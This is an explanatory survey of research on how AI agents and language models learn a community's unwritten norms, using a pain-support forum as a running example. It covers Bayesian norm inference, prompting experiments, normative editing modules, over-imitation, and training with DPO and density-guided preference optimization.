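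A prohibition in this world forbids a move with a certain effect, such as stepping onto an apple on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger and a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent dirty to clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidate norms by combining conditions and thresholds. These included sensible rules as well as absurd ones, such as a ban on moving while facing north. Each candidate began with a probability of 0.05.

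At every step, the learner predicts how the other agents would behave if each candidate norm were in force. It plans on their behalf, estimating the long-run value of each possible move, subtracting a penalty if the move would violate the norm, and treating moves of higher value as more probable. It then uses Bayes' rule to update each norm's probability based on the moves it saw. If an agent walks past a neighbour's apple to reach a more distant one, the learner raises the probability of the trespassing norm, because without that norm the detour would waste effort. Once a norm's probability reaches 0.95, the learner obeys it too.

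Two simplifications make the calculation feasible. The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms for certain. It also updates its belief in each candidate norm as if that were the only norm, because 68 candidates can form about 300 billion billion different sets.

In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed two prohibitions and three obligations. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods need millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, for which the learner's average confidence reached only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map to pay and often failed, which the learner took as evidence that there was no such duty.

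By the end, the learner had found 83 per cent of the norms the agents were following, but these made up only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted. Some errors came from situations that never arose. The agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden then. Other errors arose because the learner assessed each candidate norm separately. An agent that cleans the river when it is 30 per cent dirty also satisfies a rule about cleaning it at 40 per cent, so its behaviour counts as evidence for both rules. A newcomer to the pain forum could likewise infer separate bans on recommending magnesium, supplements and yoga.

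The norms raised the group's total rewards and left fewer fields barren. Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether norms could outlive the agents that first held them. They started with six agents, two for each role, and replaced each one at the end of its life with a newcomer that knew no norms. The prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when they lived for 600. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and the agents resampled the norms they were trying to follow every ten steps, so they often dropped an obligation halfway through.

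In a last experiment, three agents began with no norms. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that those rules did exist. The group converged on a shared set of rules, including many silly ones, such as not moving while facing east. An assumption that helps a newcomer learn existing norms can therefore also create new ones. This is a reason for caution about a forum where several models learn from one another's posts.

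### When the true norm is not on the list

The forum's norm has an exception for advice that somebody has asked for. Suppose the newcomer overlooks this and considers only "never give advice" and "no norm". It reads 100 old replies in which every tip answered a request and nobody minded. If ten of the replies contain tips, the likelihood ratio favours "never give advice" by about a million to one. If 20 do, it favours "no norm" by about 90 million to one. Both conclusions are wrong, and which one the newcomer reaches depends on how many posters happened to ask for help.

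This is an instance of a general result, which Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*: when the truth is not among the candidates, belief settles on the candidate closest to the data, and collecting more data usually doesn't help. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes that even when two candidates are equally bad, chance can leave an observer strongly convinced of one of them.

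Jewson reviews one precaution, which weakens the evidence by raising each likelihood ratio to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, the ten advice-free replies give a ratio of about 10 instead of 99, and the newcomer ends up 71 per cent sure. This limits overconfidence but can't add the missing norm. The ratio of a million for "never give advice" would still be about a thousand.

*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces a fixed list of candidate norms with a grammar that can generate endlessly many, including norms with exceptions. The program starts from a random norm, repeatedly rewrites part of it, and tends to keep the versions that explain the observations better. Simpler norms start with higher probabilities, and "no norm" starts with 0.5. Cranefield and Dhiman tested the program on a simulated robot arm that sorted blocks into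 three zones. The hidden norm was that after a red block went into zone 1, the next block moved had to go into zone 2, though a square block could go into zone 3 instead. The program ranked this norm, or an equivalent one, as the most probable provided the robot ignored it no more than a quarter of the time.

Somebody still has to write the grammar, and it is hard to imagine one that covers everything people might object to on a forum. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could propose candidate norms in ordinary language and judge whether conduct complies with them.

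### Ten replies that amount to one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each reply is separate evidence. In a real thread, members read the earlier replies before they write. If the first person offers sympathy and nine others follow her lead, the ten replies may be worth little more than one. Counted as one reply, they raise the probability of the norm to 0.28 instead of 0.96. Ten replies by one member pose a similar problem, since they may reflect only her own dislike of giving advice.

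Sanctions can cluster too. One sharp answer to the magnesium tip may encourage five more, and a newcomer that multiplied by 25 for each reply would be almost certain after a single incident. It would do better to count threads than replies, and to look for the same reaction from different people on different days. It would still need to guard against accounts that stage their reactions and to discount threads from before a norm changed.

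### Two camps on one forum

Communities often disagree about their norms. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) describes users of the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu arguing about new arrivals, including men who had downloaded the app for the World Cup. Some users welcomed the newcomers, some explained what the community expected, and some sanctioned individuals. They disagreed about where the community's boundary should lie and who should maintain it. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) lists conflict between moderators and members over unpopular rules as an important source of trouble in online communities.

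Suppose that half the pain forum's members hold the no-advice norm and the other half have never cared about it. In 40 replies, the newcomer would see about 31 without advice and 9 with it. Each reply with advice has a likelihood ratio of 0.125, and the ratios for all 40 replies multiply to about 0.011, which lowers the probability of the norm from 0.2 to 0.003. The newcomer would then start recommending remedies such as magnesium, and half the members would resent it.

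The error comes from considering only two possibilities, that everyone holds the norm or that nobody does. A better list would include norms held by only part of the group, such as the longstanding members or the people who post at night. The newcomer would then need to track who sanctions whom, and would have less evidence about each part. Assuming shared norms is still reasonable as a starting point, because most newcomers have seen only a few threads and could hardly learn anything if they treated every member as a separate case.

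### Rates the newcomer has to guess

The result also depends heavily on the rates. The newcomer can count how many replies contain advice, but the 60 per cent figure describes how the same members would behave without the norm, which nobody can observe. If they would leave out advice 90 per cent of the time anyway, ten advice-free replies raise the probability only to 0.30.

The chance of a sanction is just as uncertain. On Reddit, moderators removed only about one in twenty comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016, and about one in ten in 2020, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022). Removals leave out downvotes and angry replies, so the full rate of sanctions must be higher. If only one violation in ten drew a reaction on the pain forum, though, the ratio for the newcomer's own sanctioned tip would fall from 25 to 5. The ratio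 for a regular's sanctioned tip would be about 0.6, so seeing the regular corrected in public would make the norm slightly less likely, because the tip would be stronger evidence against the norm than the correction would be for it.

How strongly a sanction indicates a norm also depends on who imposes it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, told 358 participants about imaginary societies in which an authority caught somebody doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and chose whether to punish it. If the story described the authority as caring about justice, punishment made participants think the act was considerably more wrong. The effect was about half as large if the authority didn't particularly care about justice. On the forum, a member who quarrels with everybody might object to a quarter of all tips, with or without a norm. His objection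 would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not change the newcomer's odds.

A careful newcomer would therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of rates and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them. It could also borrow rates from similar communities. A language model has an advantage here because its training data includes many other forums, which gives it some basis for guessing how often people give unasked advice where nobody minds.

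## Asking a language model to infer norms from a conversation

A language model can use its knowledge of other forums without calculating anything. The moderators can paste some old threads into the prompt, add the new post and ask for a reply. They can tell the model to look for a norm or let it infer one without being told to, and they can have it write the norm down before it replies. They must also choose whether to show it only threads that went well or to include the one where the magnesium tip got no replies.

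### Norms from television dialogue

In *NORMSAGE*, an early attempt to infer the norms of whole cultures, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) built a pipeline around GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They gave it conversations from television series such as *Friends* and *Fresh Off the Boat*, documentaries, negotiations, and Chinese text messages and phone calls. They cut each conversation into five-line pieces and put each piece through three steps.

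In the first step, GPT-3 receives the piece of conversation, sometimes with a summary of the programme, and generates norms relevant to it. In the second step, GPT-3 receives each norm without the conversation and answers yes or no to whether it is a correct or acceptable social norm. The pipeline drops the norm if "yes" has less than 70 per cent of the total probability GPT-3 assigns to the two answers.

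The third step, which Fung and colleagues call grounding, checks the norm against the original conversation. GPT-3 classifies the conversation as following the norm, contradicting it or being unrelated to it. The pipeline keeps the norm if the first two labels together have at least 60 per cent of the probability. A broken norm can pass this check because breaking it also shows that it is relevant to the scene. In one scene, for example, a Mr Khan shouts over a property manager, and the pipeline keeps the norm that people should give others a chance to speak.

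Crowdworkers compared the results with those of other methods on 100 scenes, and could pick more than one winner per scene. They rated the norms from plain GPT-3 prompting among the best in 26 per cent of cases. Adding the two checks raised this to 51 per cent, and prescribing a structure for the norms as well raised it to 70 per cent. They rated the closest rule retrieved from Social Chemistry 101, the crowdsourced catalogue, among the best in 6 per cent of cases.

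The checks made many mistakes. On 100 norms that people had labelled, the correctness check was right 81 per cent of the time, and a model one-sixteenth the size did slightly better. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tended to accept norms it had generated. The grounding check was right 68 per cent of the time. This rose to 80 per cent when the prompt specified whose conduct to judge, since one speaker may break a norm while another objects.

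For a forum with unusual norms, the correctness check could do more harm than good. GPT-3 answers it from general knowledge, and recommending a remedy to someone in pain is usually fine. A rule that members must write "brimble" for "because" would look absurd. So the check would tend to delete the norms that a newcomer most needs to learn. The grounding check suits the forum better because it relies on the thread, though five lines would often be too few to include both the tip and the reaction to it.

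### Telling the model that a norm may exist

Winiarek and colleagues tested whether models pick up norms that hold in a single group. Each of their 38 chats has between 20 and 34 messages, two or three of which follow a hidden norm. The last message calls for a reply, which the model writes as one of the members. In one workplace chat, colleagues answer simple questions by pointing to a document. When somebody asked which category to use for an education stipend, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm by pointing to the staff wiki. Qwen2.5-72B broke it by naming a category, which would have been helpful almost anywhere else.

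The researchers gave eight models the same chats with four different prompts. The plain prompt asked only for the next message. The second told the model to reply to the last message and use the rest as context. The third also told it to consider the group's tone, relationships and local habits. The fourth said the conversation might contain "a repeated local pattern or norm", without saying what it was. Each model answered every chat three times under each prompt, and passed if at least two of the three replies complied.

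With the plain prompt, the models passed an average of 33.2 per cent of the chats. Neither telling them to focus on the last message (32.6 per cent) nor asking them to fit in (32.2 per cent) helped. The hint about a norm raised the average to 46.1 per cent, but the benefit varied greatly between models.

| Model | Plain prompt (% passed) | Told a norm may exist (% passed) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
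| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 84.2 | +47.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 81.6 | +34.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 47.4 | +10.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1 | 31.6 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 36.8 | +7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 26.3 | −10.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for about four-fifths of the total gain. The other six models rose only from 30 to 34 per cent on average. With 38 chats, each one is worth 2.6 points, so the fall for Mistral Medium 3.1 amounts to four chats and could easily be chance. The gain for Gemini is too large for that, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 32 to 63 points. The hint turned 18 of its 24 failures into passes and spoiled none of its 14 successes. (For several other models, the paper's counts of chats gained and lost don't match its accuracy figures. Qwen2.5-72B passes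 nine chats under the plain prompt by one count and twelve by the other.)

Gemini models also helped to build and mark the test, which complicates the Gemini result. Winiarek and colleagues discarded a chat if Gemini 3 Pro answered its last message in line with the norm without having seen the norm demonstrated. They meant to remove chats that a model could pass on general manners, but this may also have lowered Gemini's score with the plain prompt and left it more room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged all the replies, including its own.

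To check Gemini's judging, one of the researchers marked 100 replies by hand and agreed with Gemini on 85. In most of the disagreements, Gemini had failed a reply that the researcher passed, so the true scores may be somewhat higher. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 mark all the replies again, and the overall pattern was the same. The large gain for Claude Fable 5, which comes from another company, is further evidence that the hint can work.

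The four prompts don't include the most effective one that Winiarek and colleagues tried. During development, they explicitly told models to find earlier messages similar to the last one and imitate how members had responded. Models could then pass nearly every chat. The researchers left this prompt out because they wanted to know whether a model would decide for itself that the earlier conversation should govern its reply. Forum moderators don't have that reason to avoid the prompt, so they could use it.

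### The pull of the default style

Models can reproduce the pattern when told to, so many of their failures under the plain prompt probably come from their usual way of writing. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) measured this more directly in 6,000 simulated group chats, 1,000 for each of six models. Gemini 3 Flash played the three or four other members, who followed a hidden norm and sanctioned the tested model if it broke that norm. At each opportunity, the tested model could write a message, add an emoji reaction or stay silent. Its prompt did not mention a norm.

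The norms came in opposing pairs. In one pair, the pain forum's own norm was that members give advice only on request, and the opposing norm was that they offer practical help by default. A model that behaves the same way everywhere can follow at most one norm in each pair.

Models complied 99.3 per cent of the time when a group used first names and an informal tone, but only 64.3 per cent of the time when the group expected formal address. All six models showed this gap, which ranged from 27 to 44 percentage points. They also complied more often with norms that called for a full reply (97.1 per cent) than with norms that called for only a reaction (82.6 per cent). The difference between long answers (91.3 per cent) and short ones (81.7 per cent) was smaller.

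A high score on one norm can therefore mean that a group happens to like the model's default style. To find out whether a model has learned from their threads, the moderators would have to test it on a norm that conflicts with that style. The norm about advice is a good candidate, since developers train chat models to be helpful and a list of remedies seems helpful.

### Making the model write the norm down first

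If a model states the norm before it replies, the moderators can read and correct that statement. Wynn and colleagues tested whether stating the norm first also improves the reply. In their experiment, the newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model that has to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Two other agents, both running on GPT-5 Nano, discuss each question with it over three rounds. They share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message follows a hidden norm. Otherwise they answer "No response." whatever the fault was.

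There are 48 norms, and knowing good manners would not help anyone guess them. One requires a dagger symbol somewhere in the message, another the word "true" exactly twice, and another that the message end with "klomble". In each run of 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches the other two agents at first, then gradually takes part more.

In the simplest version, which Wynn and colleagues call memory-only, the software adds to the newcomer's prompt a record of what it sent and received in the last ten debates. The newcomer has instructions to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if the others won't engage, but they don't mention norms. The newcomer answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly, far fewer than when the other agents shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even with Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, this version rarely followed the norm.

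The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second model that rewrites the newcomer's draft before anyone else sees it. They built four versions and ran each on GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B. The pain forum could use the same designs. Suppose its newcomer has drafted "That sounds awful. Have you tried magnesium?"

**Direct Edit** uses a single step. The module receives old conversations between established members and edits the draft to match how they communicate, without writing out the norm. On the forum, it might delete the second sentence because nothing like it appears in the threads.

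**Infer + Edit** uses two calls. In the first, the module reads the old conversations and summarises the norm in one or two sentences, such as "Members respond with sympathy and do not suggest remedies." In the second, it edits the draft to fit that summary, without seeing the conversations again.

The **Contrastive** module also states a norm, but uses failures as well as successes. It collects conversations in which the newcomer got no useful answer and compares them with conversations between established members. It looks for the simplest rule that the members follow and the newcomer breaks. After later debates, it checks the rule against the new evidence, revises it if necessary, and edits the next draft to follow it.

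The Theory of Mind module is named after the ability to work out what other people believe. It compares the members' messages with the newcomer's, then writes down its best guess at the norm and what remains uncertain. It also estimates what each of the other agents takes the norm to be and whether that agent is demonstrating or enforcing it. It combines these into a revised statement of the norm, which it uses to edit the draft.

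Direct Edit did best overall, following the norm in 61 per cent of its messages. Infer + Edit varied widely by model, following the norm 12 per cent of the time with GPT-5 Nano, 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B. Stating the norm first hurt the two weaker models much more than the strongest.

This is probably because the editing step can't correct a mistake in the summary. If a weak model writes "give clear, well-structured reasoning" and leaves out the dagger, the editing step can't recover it. Direct Edit rewrites with the original conversations as input, so it can reproduce a feature that it couldn't have described. On the pain forum, a summary could easily become "never give advice" and lose the exception for members who ask.

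Theory of Mind recovered some of the loss. In a smaller comparison on six norms with Qwen3 8B, its messages followed the norm 20 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for Infer + Edit. The 20 per cent average has a standard error of about 15 points, so the comparison is rough. Having the module also estimate its confidence, or guess what the other agents thought of the newcomer, added about one point. Guessing the other agents' views required 40 per cent more model calls per update.

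These scores reflect both inference and execution, because a model can infer a norm correctly and still fail to follow it. Modules did best when they had to insert a symbol or a fixed phrase, averaging 61 per cent, but averaged only 17 per cent when a word had to appear an exact number of times. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm to begin messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but followed the same kind of norm for "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. The two norms are equally simple, so the difference must come from the words themselves or the conversations the model was given.

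The comparison with the memory-only version also changes two things at once. The prompts for the modules that state a norm include the information that the other agents follow a hidden rule, but the newcomer with only a memory isn't given this information. Winiarek and colleagues found that this information alone can make a large difference to some models. Direct Edit isn't given it either, but it is instructed to imitate the members, much like the prompt that nearly solved the 38 chats.

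### Showing the model what draws a sanction

A collection of good threads shows what members do but not what they would punish. Examples of both were expected to help the Contrastive module, but it learned some norms well and never followed others. With Qwen3 8B, for example, it complied 79 per cent of the time with a norm requiring a star symbol, and never with one requiring a star emoji.

Some of these failures may come from the module's instructions. Its prompt for editing drafts requires plain text without special characters, but about a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. A model that had correctly inferred the star emoji would have had to violate the prompt to use it. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against showing a model its failures.

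Jacniacki and Bilski tested models in chats that were closer to life on a forum, because the model made its own mistake and then saw the reaction. The other members might correct it openly, make an oblique remark, mock it with a parody, post a disapproving emoji, change the subject or ignore it. A separate model then judged whether the tested model repaired the mistake within three turns by apologising, retracting what it had said or changing its manner.

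Claude Opus 4.7 made a repair after 84.3 per cent of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7 per cent. The four models with downloadable weights did worse: 71.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, 65.7 for Qwen2.5-72B, 62.3 for Llama 3.3 70B and 57.6 for Mistral Medium 3.1. In one chat about a cabin holiday, where members expected one-line answers, Llama kept posting long messages about board games and the kitchen after four sanctions.

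Open correction, such as a longtime member pointing out that nobody asked for advice, worked best, leading to a repair 80.4 per cent of the time. Parody, such as posting "have you tried MAGNESIUM??", worked worst, at 61.4 per cent, perhaps because a model can mistake a mocking echo of its own words for agreement. This suggests that open correction helps a model more than parody does, though the gap is approximate because the simulated members delivered their assigned kind of sanction in only about 72 per cent of the chats with a breach.

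A repair doesn't prove that the model noticed the sanction. In one chat about a software fault, the norm was to answer in a word or a line. When a colleague asked whether the tests were passing, Claude Opus 4.7 explained what the tests didn't cover, and another colleague moved on without responding. The judging model counted Claude's next message as a concise repair, but that message was longer than the one that had broken the norm. Members sanctioned the model in over 99 per cent of the chats where it broke the norm, which leaves too few unsanctioned breaches for a comparison.

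Jacniacki and Bilski also looked for signs of learning before any sanction. For each chat in which the model broke a norm, they counted how often other members had demonstrated the norm before the first breach, and measured the share of the model's later actions that broke it again. If models learn from demonstrations, a model that has seen more of them should break the norm less often afterward. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other four models.

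The correlation is modest evidence that the two stronger models were using what they had seen. Easy norms could produce the same correlation without any learning, because a model would first break an easy norm late, after many demonstrations, and would seldom break it again. But easy norms should then have had a similar effect on the four weaker models, and they didn't.

### Copying the habits along with the norm

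A newcomer that imitates everything will usually satisfy the norm, but it will also copy members' habits that nobody enforces. Copying these habits, whether along with the norm or instead of it, is called over-imitation. On the pain forum, a newcomer that over-imitates would end every post with "soft evening".

Wynn and colleagues tested for over-imitation by giving individual agents habits that had no effect on whether they would talk to the newcomer. Modules that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, and many combinations of module and model copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which are meant to attend to sanctions, did somewhat better than Infer + Edit but still over-imitated.

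In one debate the norm required a lightning bolt, but the other agents also habitually used a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind module's written hypothesis wrongly required all four in every message. It also gave them made-up uses, with bolts to mark paragraphs and stars for secondary points in lists. In another debate the norm required a star, but the Contrastive module's hypothesis required "velmish" and left out the star.

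Copying a harmless habit can be a sensible precaution. A newcomer that includes all four markers gets its answers, and leaving one out to see what happens would risk losing them. For Direct Edit, the instructions also call for a message that matches how the members communicate, which includes their habits.

Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that would use up most of that if the newcomer copied them, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. A newcomer that could tell the norm from the habits would keep the dagger, which was the norm, and drop habits such as the sonnet.

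Nearly every combination got much worse. Even Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used, lost more than half of its performance with every module, both in answering the questions and in following the norm. The two losses are connected because a newcomer that breaks the norm no longer receives the others' reasoning. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. Some of the drop may have occurred simply because a dagger is harder to spot in a conversation full of sonnets, but a model that had already identified the norm shouldn't have needed to find it again.

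The researchers contrast this with children, who also over-imitate, often because they think a pointless action is the proper way of doing something. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual experiment, in which someone gets a reward using one action that works and another that plainly does nothing. Most children copy both. If a puppet then leaves out the useless action, they often tell it it made a mistake, which suggests they think everyone is supposed to do it.

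Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a downside for them, an adjustment the models failed to make. Children are not always selective, though. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) tested 89 preschoolers who had seen one person do wrong and another help the victim. At first the children copied both people equally, and they preferred the helper's way only after they knew that the task had more than one solution. The comparison with models is loose, since a child with a puzzle box and a module that edits text are doing very different things.

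Stronger models may be less prone to the problem. When Li and colleagues gave every other agent an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm. However, they tested this with only eight norms, all of which the model had already mastered.

Better-chosen examples might help too. A newcomer can tell a norm from a habit only by seeing cases where someone follows one without the other. The pain forum's moderators could therefore include a magnesium tip that ended with "soft evening" and still met with silence, and a sympathetic reply that drew thanks without the sign-off. None of the four modules selects its examples this way, though Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should test whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a particular feature.

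### What to put in the forum's prompt

With a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5, the moderators should add a sentence to the prompt saying that the forum may have a norm about how to answer posts like the new one. This hint helped those two models far more than asking them to fit in. Telling the model to find similar old posts and imitate the replies might work even better. The hint helped most of the other models only a little, so moderators using one of those would need to test it on old posts before relying on it.

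A model strong enough to write the norm down correctly should do so, mainly because a moderator can then delete "sign off with 'soft evening'" or add "unless the member asks". The editing step should still include the threads, in case the summary leaves something out. A small model would do better to imitate the members directly, though the moderators then have to accept the sign-off too.

The case for including failures that drew sanctions is weaker. They reduced over-imitation somewhat, and the better models usually changed their behavior after a sanction, but nobody has compared the same prompt with and without well-chosen failures. If the moderators include them, they should pick threads where somebody openly said what was wrong.

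## Training a model on what a community accepts

Including threads in a prompt adds computation to every reply, and only a small part of a long archive will fit. A developer could instead train a model on the whole archive. This usually requires preference labels, which people produce by reading two possible replies to the same post and marking the better one. The pain forum would struggle to get these labels, because its moderators can't label thousands of pairs and hired strangers don't know the norm about advice.

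An acceptance signal is indirect evidence that a community approves of a message, such as upvotes, replies or the message not being removed. Comparing upvotes is the simplest way to turn such signals into labels, but early replies collect more votes because more people see them. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) therefore treats one reply as preferred to another only if it appeared later and still received at least twice as many upvotes. For example, if a reply recommending magnesium at 9 a.m. gets 4 upvotes and a sympathetic reply at noon gets 12, the two form a usable pair.

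### Direct preference optimization

To learn from such pairs, developers used to have to train a scoring model and then use reinforcement learning, as in Constitutional AI. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs in a single stage.

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training, called the reference model. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

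loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] )

Here x is the post, y₁ is the preferred reply and y₂ is the other reply. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply y to post x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model.

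Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of "that sounds like a miserable night" and halves the probability of "have you tried magnesium?" With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change the model most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could ruin the model's writing.

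The method needs no scoring model because it can compare replies using only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give them. The older procedure trains a model to earn high scores while staying close to the reference. In the exact solution to that problem, a reply's score equals β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the post. Two replies to the same post share that term, so it cancels when the method compares them.

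### Density-guided response optimization

Votes don't always yield usable pairs, and some communities have no votes. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (March 2026), Gerard and Volkova propose making the pairs from the text of accepted replies. They assume that a reply is probably acceptable if it resembles many replies that the community accepted in similar situations.

The method (DGRO) measures resemblance using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program called an encoder assigns to texts. The numbers work like coordinates, and the encoder places texts with similar meanings close together. For example, "I barely slept" would be near "awake all night again" and far from a question about parking.

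On the pain forum, DGRO would work like this:

1. Embed the old posts and the replies that the forum accepted.
2. Take a post and find the old posts closest to it. Gerard and Volkova use the nearest 150.
3. Embed several candidate replies to the post.
4. Estimate the local density around each candidate, meaning how closely the accepted replies to those 150 posts crowd around it.
5. Label the candidate with the higher density as preferred and the one with the lower density as dispreferred, then train the model on the pair with DPO.

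The fourth step uses a kernel, a function that gives an accepted reply a value near 1 if it is close to the candidate and near 0 if it is far away. For a distance d and a kernel width w, the value is exp(−d² / 2w²). The density estimate is the average over the accepted replies. In a small invented case with three accepted replies and a width of 1:

| Candidate reply | Distances to accepted replies | Kernel values | Mean |
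|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds like a miserable night" | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.88, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.70 |
| "Have you tried magnesium?" | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.09 |

The sympathetic reply becomes the preferred one.

Restricting the estimate to similar posts could help with the forum's exception for members who ask for advice. A post that asks for remedies should have neighbours that also ask for them, and members will have accepted remedies in reply to those. The model could then learn "unless asked" without anybody writing it down. But if the encoder responds mainly to subject matter, it will place "my back is agony, what helps?" beside "my back is agony, I can't face tomorrow", and the model will be less able to tell when the exception applies.

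The method can also rank candidates when none of them is good. In one of Gerard and Volkova's examples, people in an eating disorder community were discussing whether it was safe to buy the drug semaglutide from compounding pharmacies. One candidate reply was a muddled question about the shortage, and the other was a definition of the keto diet. Both were far from anything the community had accepted, so the density estimates were mostly noise, and DGRO ranked the keto definition higher. The man with the numb groin would pose the same problem, since the forum probably has few posts like his.

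### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova first tested the density estimate without training a language model. They took pairs of Reddit replies where votes showed which one members preferred, hid the votes, and counted how often the preferred reply had the higher density. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared the results with those of a supervised model trained on labelled preferences and a density estimate based on replies from the whole subreddit.

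| Subreddit | Density, whole subreddit (%) | Density, similar posts (%) | Supervised model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskHistorians | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| AskHR | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| AskScienceFiction | 49 | 65 | 72 |
| AskSocialScience | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| ChangeMyView | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| AskBaking | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| AskCulinary | 51 | 57 | 72 |

Local density was right 57 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for the supervised model. It tended to do better on pairs with more lopsided votes.

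The test estimated density from both preferred and dispreferred replies, so it measured how typical a reply was of everything people posted in similar threads, including what members disliked. Typical replies evidently get more votes in these subreddits. The method might work less well on the pain forum if newcomers often posted remedies and the moderators left them up, because each new magnesium tip would then resemble many earlier replies and score as typical, even if members disliked it.

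The researchers then used density to train Pythia-2.8B, a very small language model by current standards, with 2.8 billion weights. They applied DGRO to eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and to Russian-language communities documenting a conflict on the social network VKontakte. They mainly compared it with plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a community's messages without showing it any dispreferred ones.

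DGRO's replies beat those from plain fine-tuning in 57.6 per cent of comparisons for the forums, 56.9 per cent for Twitter and 55.3 per cent for VKontakte. For Reddit, the figure is 58.8 per cent in the paper's text but 53.8 per cent in its table of results. The lower figure, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, would be barely better than chance.

The judges in these contests were three language models, GPT-5-nano, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash. On 200 examples that human experts also judged, the models' combined verdict matched the expert majority 78.4 per cent of the time. Random errors by the judges would make DGRO's lead look smaller than it is, but a shared bias, such as one towards tidy prose, could create a lead that community members wouldn't recognise.

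DGRO won more easily, in 60 to 66 per cent of comparisons, against the same small model prompted with examples from the community. This is weak evidence that training works better than prompting today, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are far better than that small model at using what is in a prompt, and the researchers didn't compare DGRO with a model that strong.

### Training one model for many communities

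DGRO fits a model to one community, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained each model to serve many communities by putting the subreddit's name in front of each question. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of answers from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They trained a Llama-2 7B model for each topic, first on the preferred answers alone and then on the pairs with DPO. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

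Models trained with subreddit names beat models trained without them in 55 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the topic. To check whether the particular name mattered, the researchers gave the trained models the name of a random subreddit on the same topic. These answers won only 41 to 48 per cent of comparisons against answers written with the right name. The models had therefore learned something about individual communities, though the gap is modest.

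In a smaller test on eight subreddits, human judges preferred answers from the models trained with names 46.5 per cent of the time and those from the other models 37.1 per cent of the time; the rest were ties. Only 13 per cent of the judges used the subreddit daily, and those who didn't know it browsed it for five to ten minutes before they began.

Naming the community made little difference when the models had trained only on preferred answers, but it helped once they had also seen what members liked less. Failures seem to be useful in training, though the evidence for including them in a prompt is weak. A name helps only if the training data covers that community, so the pain forum would have to contribute its own pairs.

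Two benchmarks suggest that models without such training are poor at predicting what particular communities like. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, January 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 items built from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a model is given a community profile, a post and about four replies, and has to pick the reply that members preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Models did worse on small communities than on popular ones.

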